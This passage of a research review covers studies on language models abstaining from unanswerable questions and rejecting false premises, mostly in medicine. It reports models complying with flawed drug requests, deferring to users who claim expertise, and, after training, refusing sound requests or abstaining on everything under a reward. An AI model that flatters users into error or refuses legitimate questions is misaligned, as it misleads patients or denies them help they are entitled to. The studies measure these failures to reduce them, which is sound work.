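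Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found the same pattern across six model families, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing. The ordinary versions were better at abstaining than at answering, while the reasoning versions were better at answering. All the reasoning models were worse at abstaining than the 83 people whose answers the researchers analyzed.

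These results are mostly about missing information. Only four of the collections in AbstentionBench test false premises, and the 24-point average combines them with questions that are vague, subjective, out of date or impossible to answer. False premises were hard even for models without reasoning training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct abstained or objected on 53% of them, compared with 79% of the questions with unknown answers. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did better than GPT-4o on two of the false-premise collections, though it abstained slightly less overall. The two are not a matched pair, but the result suggests that a model can start abstaining less often without accepting more false premises.

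### Noticing the fault and answering anyway

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave five reasoning models 1,000 unanswerable problems from Shi, Zhao and Song's collection and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. Most of the models failed to do so on more than half of the problems. Some invented the missing details, while others repeated the same reasoning until they reached the 10,000-token limit.

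The researchers then interrupted the failed attempts and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had been repeating itself, it correctly abstained in at least one of these interruptions. The models could also often explain what was wrong, but this is weaker evidence because they were asked why the problem was unanswerable, which revealed that it was.

Probes on the models' activations distinguished faulty problems from sound ones more accurately as the reasoning went on, and their accuracy mostly exceeded 80% by the end. As with the probes after supervised fine-tuning, this shows that the information was present but doesn't show that the model used it. By the end, a reasoning model may also have written "the length is missing" several times, so the probe could be partly detecting the model's own text.

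Liu and colleagues used the probes to identify when a model seemed to have detected a fault, and then steered it toward abstaining. On one test, this raised the abstention rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama from 17% to 61%, while its accuracy on answerable problems fell by only one point. If the models had failed to detect the faults, the steering would presumably have reduced accuracy on answerable problems much more.

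Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models usually identified missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning. They therefore designed a reward that penalizes reasoning past that point, which improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened the reasoning by 44%. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that a two-sentence reminder that the model may abstain also changes its behavior markedly, and interprets this as evidence that the model already represents whether it has enough information. But permission to abstain isn't always enough, since the Llama model in Liu and colleagues' test had that permission from the start and abstained on only 17% of the problems.

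### Reasoning about loaded questions

Reasoning looks somewhat better in tests with false premises. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) used about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, with five requests written for each. The requests ranged in strength from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence for the claim. Each model answered once with reasoning off or at a minimum and once with it on.

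The table shows how often the models disagreed with false claims and agreed with true ones.

| Model | False claims, little or no reasoning | False claims, reasoning | True claims, little or no reasoning | True claims, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 45.1% | 58.1% | 64.2% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.7% | 67.2% | 76.8% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 59.7% | 66.3% | 80.0% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 63.3% | 68.3% | 74.3% | 74.1% |
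| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.6% | 73.2% | 70.4% | 82.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 73.7% | 87.2% | 86.2% |

With reasoning, all six models challenged more false claims. GPT-OSS and Gemini Flash also agreed with more true ones, so they got better at telling the two apart. Qwen3-8B gained 12.5 points on false claims but lost 7 on true ones, so part of its improvement may come from disagreeing more readily.

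Even with reasoning, the models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims, and 37% to 70% when they were told to write an article. They also gave fewer neutral replies with reasoning than without it, which made most of the models less accurate on partly true claims. The researchers read 240 replies in which two reasoning models had supported false claims, and found doubts in the reasoning behind 57% of the replies.

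Reasoning helps here even though reasoning models do worse on unanswerable problems, possibly because challenging a false premise is a way of answering the question. A model that has learned always to reach a conclusion can still say "No, amoxicillin doesn't treat flu", which is definite and can be right. It has no such answer to give when a problem depends on a ladder of unknown length. The study designs also differ. Sathyanathan and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in the same model, so they measured the effect of thinking before answering. If reinforcement learning had made a model more credulous in both modes, their test would not show it.

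Christophe, Abdul and colleagues (2026), in *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs*, warn that reasoning can also help a model rationalize a user's mistake. They added a wrong suggestion to medical exam questions, with or without the claim that the user was a medical expert. Their score is roughly the share of correct answers that a model abandons for the suggestion, minus an estimate of the share that would have changed by chance. When the user claimed to be an expert, the score rose from 0.04 to 0.27 for DeepSeek V3.1 and from 0.03 to 0.15 for Kimi K2. The researchers report that reasoning models often constructed a justification for the supposed expert's answer.

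The evidence that reasoning causes this is weak. Mistral Large 3, an ordinary instruction-trained model, scored highest of the leading models, at 0.31. The best comparison is between the "Instruct" and "Thinking" versions of three Qwen3 models, but the detailed results list identical scores for these models with and without the claim of expertise, which looks like a mistake. With the plain suggestion, the smallest Thinking model gave in more than its Instruct version (0.26 to 0.19), while the two larger ones gave in slightly less. Moving the one-sentence expert role to the system prompt reduced DeepSeek's score from 0.27 to 0.10.

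### Paying for "I don't know"

If the scoring rule causes the problem, changing it should help. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, tried this with questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Their models got 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and r for "I don't know". Answering then pays only when

p > (1 + r)/2

The table shows this threshold and what each model did after training.

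| Reward for "I don't know" | Confidence needed to answer | Qwen3-4B: right / wrong / abstained | Granite-2B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 61% / 39% / 0% | 49% / 51% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60% / 33% / 7% | 46% / 46% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 56% / 27% / 16% | 15% / 6% / 78% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48% / 10% / 41% | 0% / 0% / 100% |

The results fit the arithmetic well. With four options, even a blind guess has a 25% chance of being right, so abstaining for a reward of −0.5 is never better than guessing, and neither model abstained. Before training, Qwen had to choose an answer and got 67.5% of the questions right. After training with a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, it gave about 68% fewer wrong answers but also 29% fewer right ones.

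After training, Granite abstained on every question. It had answered 46.8% of the questions correctly before training, so answering everything would have earned it about −0.06 points per question, compared with 0.3 for always abstaining. For Qwen, answering everything would have earned 0.35. The same reward can therefore make one model more careful but stop another from answering at all, depending on their accuracy before training. Each test had only about 100 questions, so small differences in the table mean little.

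*KARL* (2026) explains how such a collapse can happen early in training. If a group of sampled replies contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions always score above the group's average. A model that begins with many such groups learns to abstain before it has found the right answers. Once every reply in a group is an abstention, the scores no longer differ and learning stops. Training can also fail to teach abstention. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite almost never replied "I don't know" before training, so there was almost nothing to reward, and it still never abstained afterward.

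Several designs adjust the reward to the question. *TIAR* (2026) gives a full point for abstaining when all of a model's attempts fail, and nothing when half succeed. For models that search for information, *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) bases the reward on how likely the model was to fail before this training, and reduces it if the model starts refusing too often. These methods help a model recognize what it can't answer, but they would treat the flu question as easy if the model could reliably produce the expected number of days.

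### Paying for honest confidence

A fixed penalty suits only one level of caution. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a user for whom errors cost more would generally need a retrained model or a different one. An alternative is to have the model state its confidence and reward it for being accurate about that too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one such method, RLCR, which Damani and colleagues developed at MIT. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

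c − (q − c)²

A model with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if it reports 60% confidence, but only 0.20 if it reports 100%. The average reward is always highest when the model reports its true chance of being right. A reward for correctness alone does not depend on confidence, as *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) notes, so it does nothing specific to discourage confident errors. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same formula by averaging over all levels of risk a user might accept. A hospital could then ignore answers below 99% confidence while a student accepted anything above 50%, without retraining the model.

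The formula has weaknesses. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) observes that a right answer with a stated confidence of 0 gets no more reward than a wrong answer with the same confidence, and proposes a version that rewards them differently. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a model learns only from the confidence levels it tries, so one that nearly always reports 95% has little chance to learn that 60% would earn a higher reward. Stated confidence, like a penalty, applies to the answer rather than the question's premise, so a model could be well calibrated on exam questions and still accept a false premise.

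### Paying for the right objection

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) has the reward design closest to rewarding a model for challenging a false premise. Its unanswerable questions include ones with false premises, contradictions or missing facts. On these, the model gets 0.3 points for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 if a second model judges that it correctly explained what is wrong with the question. On an answerable question, it gets 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know".

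Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was first fine-tuned on 4,600 worked examples from several fields, including medicine. It was then trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. The difference column in the table shows refusals of unanswerable questions minus refusals of answerable ones.

| Version | Right answers, answerable questions | Refused, answerable | Refused, unanswerable | Difference (points) | Refused with the right explanation |
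|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | −9.4 | 0.6% |
| Training without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.9 | 3.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 34.6 | 37.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 52.6 | 8.5% |
| Both, no penalty for needless refusals | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 46.2 | 63.8% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 47.7 | 55.1% |

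Liang and colleagues emphasize that Abstain-R1 improved on the original model in accuracy as well as refusals. But the same training without unanswerable questions raised accuracy to 67.5%, so learning to object reduced the accuracy gain by about 10 points. That is much more than the two to four points in Shi, Zhao and Song's study, though the tests, models and share of unanswerable problems all differ.

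The model trained with reinforcement learning alone distinguished faulty questions from sound ones slightly better than the model trained with the full method, but it could seldom explain what was wrong. The worked examples in the full method seem to have taught the model to explain the fault, and for the daughter asking about amoxicillin, that explanation matters more than the refusal.

The original model's 9.4% probably makes the improvement look larger than it was. On two other tests, the original model already refused 30.0% and 82.3% of unanswerable questions, and Abstain-R1 raised these rates to 40.1% and 91.4%.

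### From mathematics to medicine and law

Mathematics is convenient for studying this because a problem's text usually contains everything needed to show that it is faulty. The same is true of some questions in medicine and law. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, without mentioning its weight. A legal question might leave out the country or the date. Training on incomplete mathematics problems could plausibly help models with such questions. Current models need the help, since abstention rates fell to near zero when the researchers removed the patient's details from questions in a medical dataset.

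To answer the flu question, a model has to know that flu is viral and use that fact. The question isn't missing any information, so practice on incomplete mathematics problems may not help. Shi, Zhao and Song say that researchers still need to test whether their remedy carries over to legal questions and clinical decisions. Jha and colleagues used medical questions, but all of them had correct answers. Liang and colleagues included medicine in their fine-tuning examples but reported only combined results for all fields.

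The harm probably carries over to specialized models more easily than the remedy. A developer who trains a medical or legal model only on exam questions with answer keys is using the rule that always favors guessing over declining to answer. Adding incomplete questions is fairly easy, since a program can delete the patient's age or the date of a contract. Questions with false premises are harder to make, because the writer must know the field well enough to be sure the premise is false. The 13% error rate in o3-mini's altered problems would matter more for these questions, since each mislabeled one would reward a model for rejecting something true.

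## Training models to reject false premises, and the cost of overdoing it

Supervised fine-tuning can also teach a model to reject false premises, even with few examples. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, trained two general assistants on 300 flawed requests about drugs. Both then rejected at least 99% of similar requests about drugs not in the training data. But they also refused a quarter or more of the reasonable requests in a small check. Later work suggests that these false alarms are a common side effect of making models more skeptical.

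### Letters about drugs that are the same

*Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts*, a press release from Mass General Brigham, the hospital system that led the study, gives an example of the requests. The user says that Tylenol has new side effects and asks for a note telling people to take acetaminophen instead. Tylenol is a brand name for acetaminophen, so a model that writes the note is telling people to switch to the same drug.

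The researchers chose 50 drugs, some common in training text and some rare, each with one brand and one generic name. They knew from earlier work that all five models could match such names almost perfectly, so ignorance couldn't explain a failure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sorted the replies by whether the tested model complied and whether it explained the mistake. Human reviewers checked 50 of its labels and disagreed with one.

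GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied with all 50 requests, Llama3-8B with 47 and Llama3-70B with 29. (The press release gives 42% as the lowest rate of compliance, but 42% is the share of requests that Llama3-70B rejected.)

The researchers then added hints to the prompt. Telling the models they could refuse raised the rejection rate to 64% for GPT-4 and 62% for GPT-4o, but had little effect on the Llama models. Permission adds no medical knowledge, so the GPT models must already have been able to make many objections they had left out. But the prompt also encouraged them to look for a logical flaw, so it may have helped them notice the mistake as well as mention it.

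The second hint was to recall how the brand and generic names were related before doing anything else. With both hints, GPT-4 and GPT-4o rejected 94% of the requests and gave the right reason. Llama3-70B rejected 92% and GPT-4o mini 62%. Llama3-8B changed in a less useful way, refusing 66% of the requests without correctly explaining why.

Chen and colleagues point out that the recall hint doesn't scale, because someone has to know in advance which fact will expose the mistake. The daughter asking about amoxicillin would have to remind the model that flu is viral.

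These five models date from 2023 and 2024, but some newer ones have the same weakness. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of 300 false claims when they were presented alone, but 10.0% when they were part of a routine task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 99.0% to 68.3%. The test was harsh because the tasks discouraged unrequested comments. The researchers also tried up to ten versions of each task, and seem to have counted a model as failing if it complied with any of them.

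### Training without the hints

To make training examples, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini answer the requests with both hints in the prompt. They used all 50 drugs and swapped the names in both directions, which gave 50 × 2 × 3 = 300 answers. They then trained GPT-4o mini and Llama3-8B to give the same answers without the hints. Training Llama took less than an hour, on computers that would cost under $10 to rent.

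The table shows the results for 100 new requests about cancer drugs, without hints.

| Model | Rejected | Rejected with the right reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, before training | 12% | 5% |
| GPT-4o mini, after training | 100% | 79% |
| Llama3-8B, before training | 30% | 0% |
| Llama3-8B, after training | 99% | 70% |

The improvement carried over to requests about performers, writers and places. These requests all contained the same kind of mistake, treating two names for one thing as names for different things. For example, a request might treat a writer and the writer's pseudonym as two people. Catching this mistake in unfamiliar fields is a real success, but the tests don't show whether the models would object to a different kind of false premise, such as that amoxicillin treats flu.

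To check for over-rejection, the researchers wrote 20 reasonable requests, based on ten real drug recalls, five imagined event cancellations and five real government announcements. After training, GPT-4o mini refused five of them (25%) and Llama3-8B refused eight (40%). Chen and colleagues conclude that the training did not lead to over-rejection, noting that the models always explained that the request might be unrealistic. A model that has never heard of a recall has some reason to doubt it. Still, both models refused more often than before training, and a medical assistant that refused two in five reasonable requests would be frustrating to use.

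Twenty requests are also too few to measure the problem precisely. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 11% to 47% for GPT-4o mini and from 22% to 61% for Llama3-8B.

The researchers also ran ten standard benchmarks and found negligible losses. The benchmarks were the three steps of the American medical licensing exam, MMLU, GPQA, TruthfulQA, BoolQ, two sets of science questions from ARC, and AlpacaEval 2, which tests how well a model follows open-ended instructions. These results show that the models kept their general knowledge. They are weaker evidence about false alarms, because in most of the benchmarks the model chooses from a few fixed answers, none of which is an objection to the question.

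All 300 training examples had a flawed request, so the models never saw a similar request that they should have fulfilled. Chen and colleagues also trained the models on these examples alone. A developer would probably mix them with ordinary medical data, and 300 examples might have much less effect among the nearly 400,000 medical questions used for MedGemma.

### False questions with true twins

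An earlier study, *Won't Get Fooled Again* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2023), did include questions with true premises. It introduced FalseQA, which later served as one of the honesty tests after fine-tuning. Twenty people wrote 2,365 questions with false premises, then changed each one as little as possible to make its premise true. For example, a request to name software developed by Edison became a request to name software developed by Bill Gates. The two questions in a pair look so similar that a model can't separate them by style alone.

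The researchers first checked whether models had the knowledge they needed. When asked whether tigers' eggs are bigger than chickens' eggs, several large models answered as if tigers laid eggs. But most of them correctly said that tigers don't lay eggs when asked directly.

In one experiment, training on 256 pairs was enough for the three largest models to classify more than 70% of new questions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then trained models to explain the false premises too, and tested whether adding general science questions to the training data would prevent false alarms.

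The table shows the results for MACAW-11B, a question-answering model. The false-alarm rate on the true twins is calculated from the published figures. Half the test questions were sound, so

false-alarm rate = challenge rate + 1 − 2 × accuracy

The last column scores answers to general questions from 0 to 100 by how closely their words match the reference answers.

| Training | False premises flagged | True twins flagged | General questions flagged | Answer score, general questions |
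|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 1% | 0% | 55 |
| 256 pairs | 81% | 23% | 24% | 24 |
| 256 pairs and general questions | 72% | 16% | 2% | 30 |
| 1,187 pairs | 89% | 15% | 13% | 32 |
| 1,187 pairs and general questions | 86% | 12% | 1% | 49 |

Adding general questions nearly eliminated false alarms on other general questions, but it lowered the challenge rate by three to nine points. Even the best version flagged 12% of the true twins, and a developer who measured false alarms only on general questions would have missed these errors. Answers to general questions also remained somewhat worse than before training.

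FalseQA's premises, such as the idea that the sun has eyes, are easy for people to reject. Hu, Luo and colleagues argue that the training brings out knowledge the model already has, and they cite other work in which premises that require expert knowledge were much harder to detect. A few hundred examples might therefore teach a medical model to mention mistakes it already notices, but wouldn't give it the knowledge to notice more.

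### When most questions are sound

Even a fairly low false-alarm rate can produce more bad challenges than good ones. Suppose a medical model gets 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a false premise. If it catches 90% of these and wrongly objects to 10% of the rest, it makes

good challenges = 0.9 × 50 = 45

bad challenges = 0.1 × 950 = 95

Only 45 of the model's 140 challenges (32%) are correct. For correct challenges to outnumber false alarms, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 45/950, or 4.7%.

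The model might still be worth using, because a missed mistake can do more harm than a needless objection. It catches 45 mistakes that a model that never objects would miss, but it also makes 95 needless objections. It therefore does less harm overall if a missed mistake is more than 95/45, or about 2.1, times as harmful as a needless objection. That is probably true of a dangerous mistake about a drug, but may not be true of a wrong date in a history question.

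In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) labeled 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and found false premises in about 13%. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 21%. At 13%, the model in the example would correctly challenge 117 questions and wrongly challenge 87.

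The rate of false premises may well be higher in medicine. Xiong, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *What Patients Really Ask*, report incorrect assumptions in a considerable portion of the patient questions they collected. They also found that such questions were more likely after earlier questions with incorrect assumptions, so a model that lets one mistake pass may face more later in the conversation.

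### Better on false premises, worse on true ones

Wang and colleagues tested several ways of making five general models more skeptical. They used four datasets: search-engine queries, questions from a Reddit forum, artificial questions built from a database of facts, and cancer questions. Each dataset included questions with false premises and questions with sound ones. Gemini 3 Flash scored the answers from 1 to 5, giving high marks for correcting a false premise and for answering a question with a sound premise without needless doubt.

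They then combined the two average scores, F for false-premise questions and T for sound ones, using their estimate from WildChat:

overall score = 0.13 × F + 0.87 × T

In almost all settings, methods that did better on false premises did worse on sound questions, and simply asking the model to answer gave the best overall score. The table shows results for Gemini 3 Flash answering the cancer questions without supporting documents. The scores are calculated from the published distributions of marks.

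| Method | False-premise questions | Sound questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 2.19 | 5.00 | 4.63 |
| First decide whether the question has a false assumption | 4.70 | 1.21 | 1.66 |
| Prompt optimized on false-premise questions only | 4.90 | 2.56 | 2.86 |
| Prompt optimized on both kinds of question | 3.01 | 4.89 | 4.65 |

The last two rows show how much the choice of examples matters. An automatic method repeatedly rewrote the prompt and kept the versions that scored well. When all the examples contained false premises, the resulting prompt made Gemini object to most sound questions. Gemini did better with a prompt developed from both kinds of question, correcting more false premises than when it answered directly and doing only slightly worse on sound questions.

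This balanced prompt does better than direct answering when more than about 12% of questions have a false premise, so the two are almost tied at 13%. It might be a good choice for a medical service. But on the Reddit questions, a prompt optimized in the same way gained about 0.4 points on false premises and lost about as much on sound questions. Because sound questions are far more common, its overall score fell from about 4.9 to 4.6.

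The cancer questions come from *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which found a similar tradeoff. In one question, a user says that companions have told her mother that advanced lymphoma is not treated, and asks what to expect. A good reply would explain that even advanced lymphoma can sometimes be cured. None of the 17 models tested fully corrected more than 43% of the 585 false premises, partly because the researchers kept only questions that had already fooled GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

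An optimized warning prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of correcting false premises to 80%. But the model also reported false premises in 41% of 150 questions that physicians had judged sound, and the warnings reduced scores on other medical benchmarks by 10% on average. According to *Cancer-Myth*'s project page, the prompt was optimized on a mix of benchmarks that included the sound questions, so including them does not guarantee a balanced result.

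The 41% probably overstates how often the model would object to ordinary questions. Language models wrote the 150 sound questions to contain a false premise, but physicians found none in them, so the questions are likely to look suspicious. In *FPCO-Dialog* (2026), which tests models on conversations about images, the models wrongly corrected only about 1% of true premises on average. Models can therefore raise very few false alarms, at least when an image shows them the facts and nothing in particular makes them look for errors.

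### A medical model as fact checker

To find out why the skeptical methods objected so often, Wang and colleagues gave models the assumptions behind the cancer questions and asked whether each was true or false. Without documents, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 93% of the false assumptions but also 67% of the true ones. The researchers conclude that the models tend to reject whatever they can't verify.

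This test included Med42-8B, a medical model, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a general assistant of the same family and size. The comparison is nearly matched and covers both true and false premises, which is rare. The table shows the share of each kind that the models rejected.

| Documents supplied | Med42-8B, false / true | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, false / true | Difference for Med42 (points) | Difference for Llama (points) |
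|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% / 69% | 97% / 78% | 26 | 19 |
| Four passages | 96% / 67% | 94% / 58% | 29 | 36 |
| All passages | 98% / 79% | 100% / 84% | 19 | 16 |

Med42, the medical model, was better at telling true from false in two conditions and worse in one, and both models averaged about 24 points. With 100 false assumptions and 116 true ones, gaps of this size could easily be due to chance. Medical training doesn't seem to have made Med42 much better or worse at this task. But the models had to judge each assumption, so the test can't show whether medical training changes how often a model objects without being asked.

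### The wrong true questions

Wang and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, following the FalseQA approach. For the cancer dataset, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on cancer questions with false premises and on sound science questions about other subjects. The trained model clearly corrected 89% of new false premises, up from 1%. But it also objected to all 100 sound cancer questions, although it had objected to none before training.

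The model had probably learned to object whenever a question was about cancer, since that rule worked perfectly on its training data. General questions can't correct this, because the model learns from them only that it doesn't need to object to questions on other subjects.

For the Reddit dataset, the researchers trained the model on both false-premise questions and sound questions from the same forum. After training, it objected to only about 5% of sound questions, up from 2%. But it clearly corrected only 19% of the false premises, down from 24%. These questions often depend on specialist knowledge, so the model may not have known enough to tell which premises were false, which would have limited how much training it to object could help.

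### Choosing the examples

For someone specializing a medical model, these results suggest pairing each false-premise question with a similar question whose premise is true. The flu question could be paired with one asking how many days of amoxicillin will clear a mother's strep throat, which is bacterial. The example answers should correct the premise of the first question and simply answer the second.

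The training data should also include ordinary medical questions and sound questions about other subjects, so that the model doesn't learn to object to a question just because it is about medicine or an unfamiliar subject. Some false premises should appear inside routine tasks, such as summarizing a leaflet, because models often fail to correct them there.

*MedRedFlag* (2026) could supply realistic false premises. It contains more than 1,100 health questions from Reddit that call for redirection instead of a direct answer. A developer would still have to write a matching version of each question with a true premise and have someone with medical knowledge check both versions.

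| Choice | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Train on examples that deserve an objection | Chen and colleagues raised rejection to at least 99% | Tested alone, but not as part of full medical training |
| Give each false premise a true twin | Hu and colleagues trained on pairs, but did not compare this with training on unpaired questions | Mostly inference |
| Add general questions | MACAW's false alarms on general questions fell from 13% to 1% | Tested |
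| Add sound questions from the field | Without them, Wang and colleagues' model objected to every sound cancer question | Harm of leaving them out tested, benefit in medicine inferred |
| Put some false premises in routine tasks | Models make fewer corrections in such tasks | Inference |
| Choose the share of flawed examples | One in ten was enough for most models in reinforcement learning on mathematics | Inference for medicine |

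### Testing before and after

The developer should set aside test questions before training begins. A useful set might have 400 medical questions with false premises, 400 matching questions with true premises, and 400 ordinary questions from other fields. Some of the false premises should contain kinds of mistakes that the training examples don't cover. Otherwise, a model that had learned only to spot duplicate drug names could get a perfect score.

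The base model and the specialized model should answer the same questions with the same prompt and settings. Graders should not know which model wrote a reply, and should count challenges, refusals without a reason, and direct answers separately. A third model, trained on the same medical data but without the objection examples, would show how much effect those examples had. This is ordinary experimental design, but none of the studies above used all of it.

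The number of questions limits how small a change the test can detect. If the rate is p and each run has n questions, a change is hard to tell from chance unless it is larger than about

1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

This formula treats the two runs as independent and uses the usual 95% confidence level. With 400 questions and rates near 50%, the threshold is 1.96 × √(0.5/400), or 6.9 percentage points, so a drop in the challenge rate from 52% to 47% would be too small to show that the training had done harm. For rates near 5%, where the false-alarm rate would ideally be, the threshold is about 3 points.

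A real change of 7 points would pass this threshold only about half the time. With 400 questions, a change would need to be about 10 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. Lowering the threshold to 3 points would take about 2,100 questions per run when rates are near 50%. Many published tests are much smaller. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, for example, used 110 false-premise questions, and the 95% interval for the abstention rate runs from 22.7% to 40.0%.

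Using the same questions in both runs allows a more sensitive comparison, because the developer can look only at the questions where the outcome changed. If d is the share of questions that changed in either direction, the threshold is about

1.96 × √(d/n)

Suppose the outcome changed on 80 of the 400 questions, so d is 0.2. The threshold is then 4.4 points instead of 6.9. If the specialized model stopped challenging the premise in 50 of those 80 questions and started challenging it in the other 30, the challenge rate fell by 20/400, or 5 points. That would be reasonable evidence that the model had become less likely to object. The developer would then check the twins to see whether its false alarms had fallen too.
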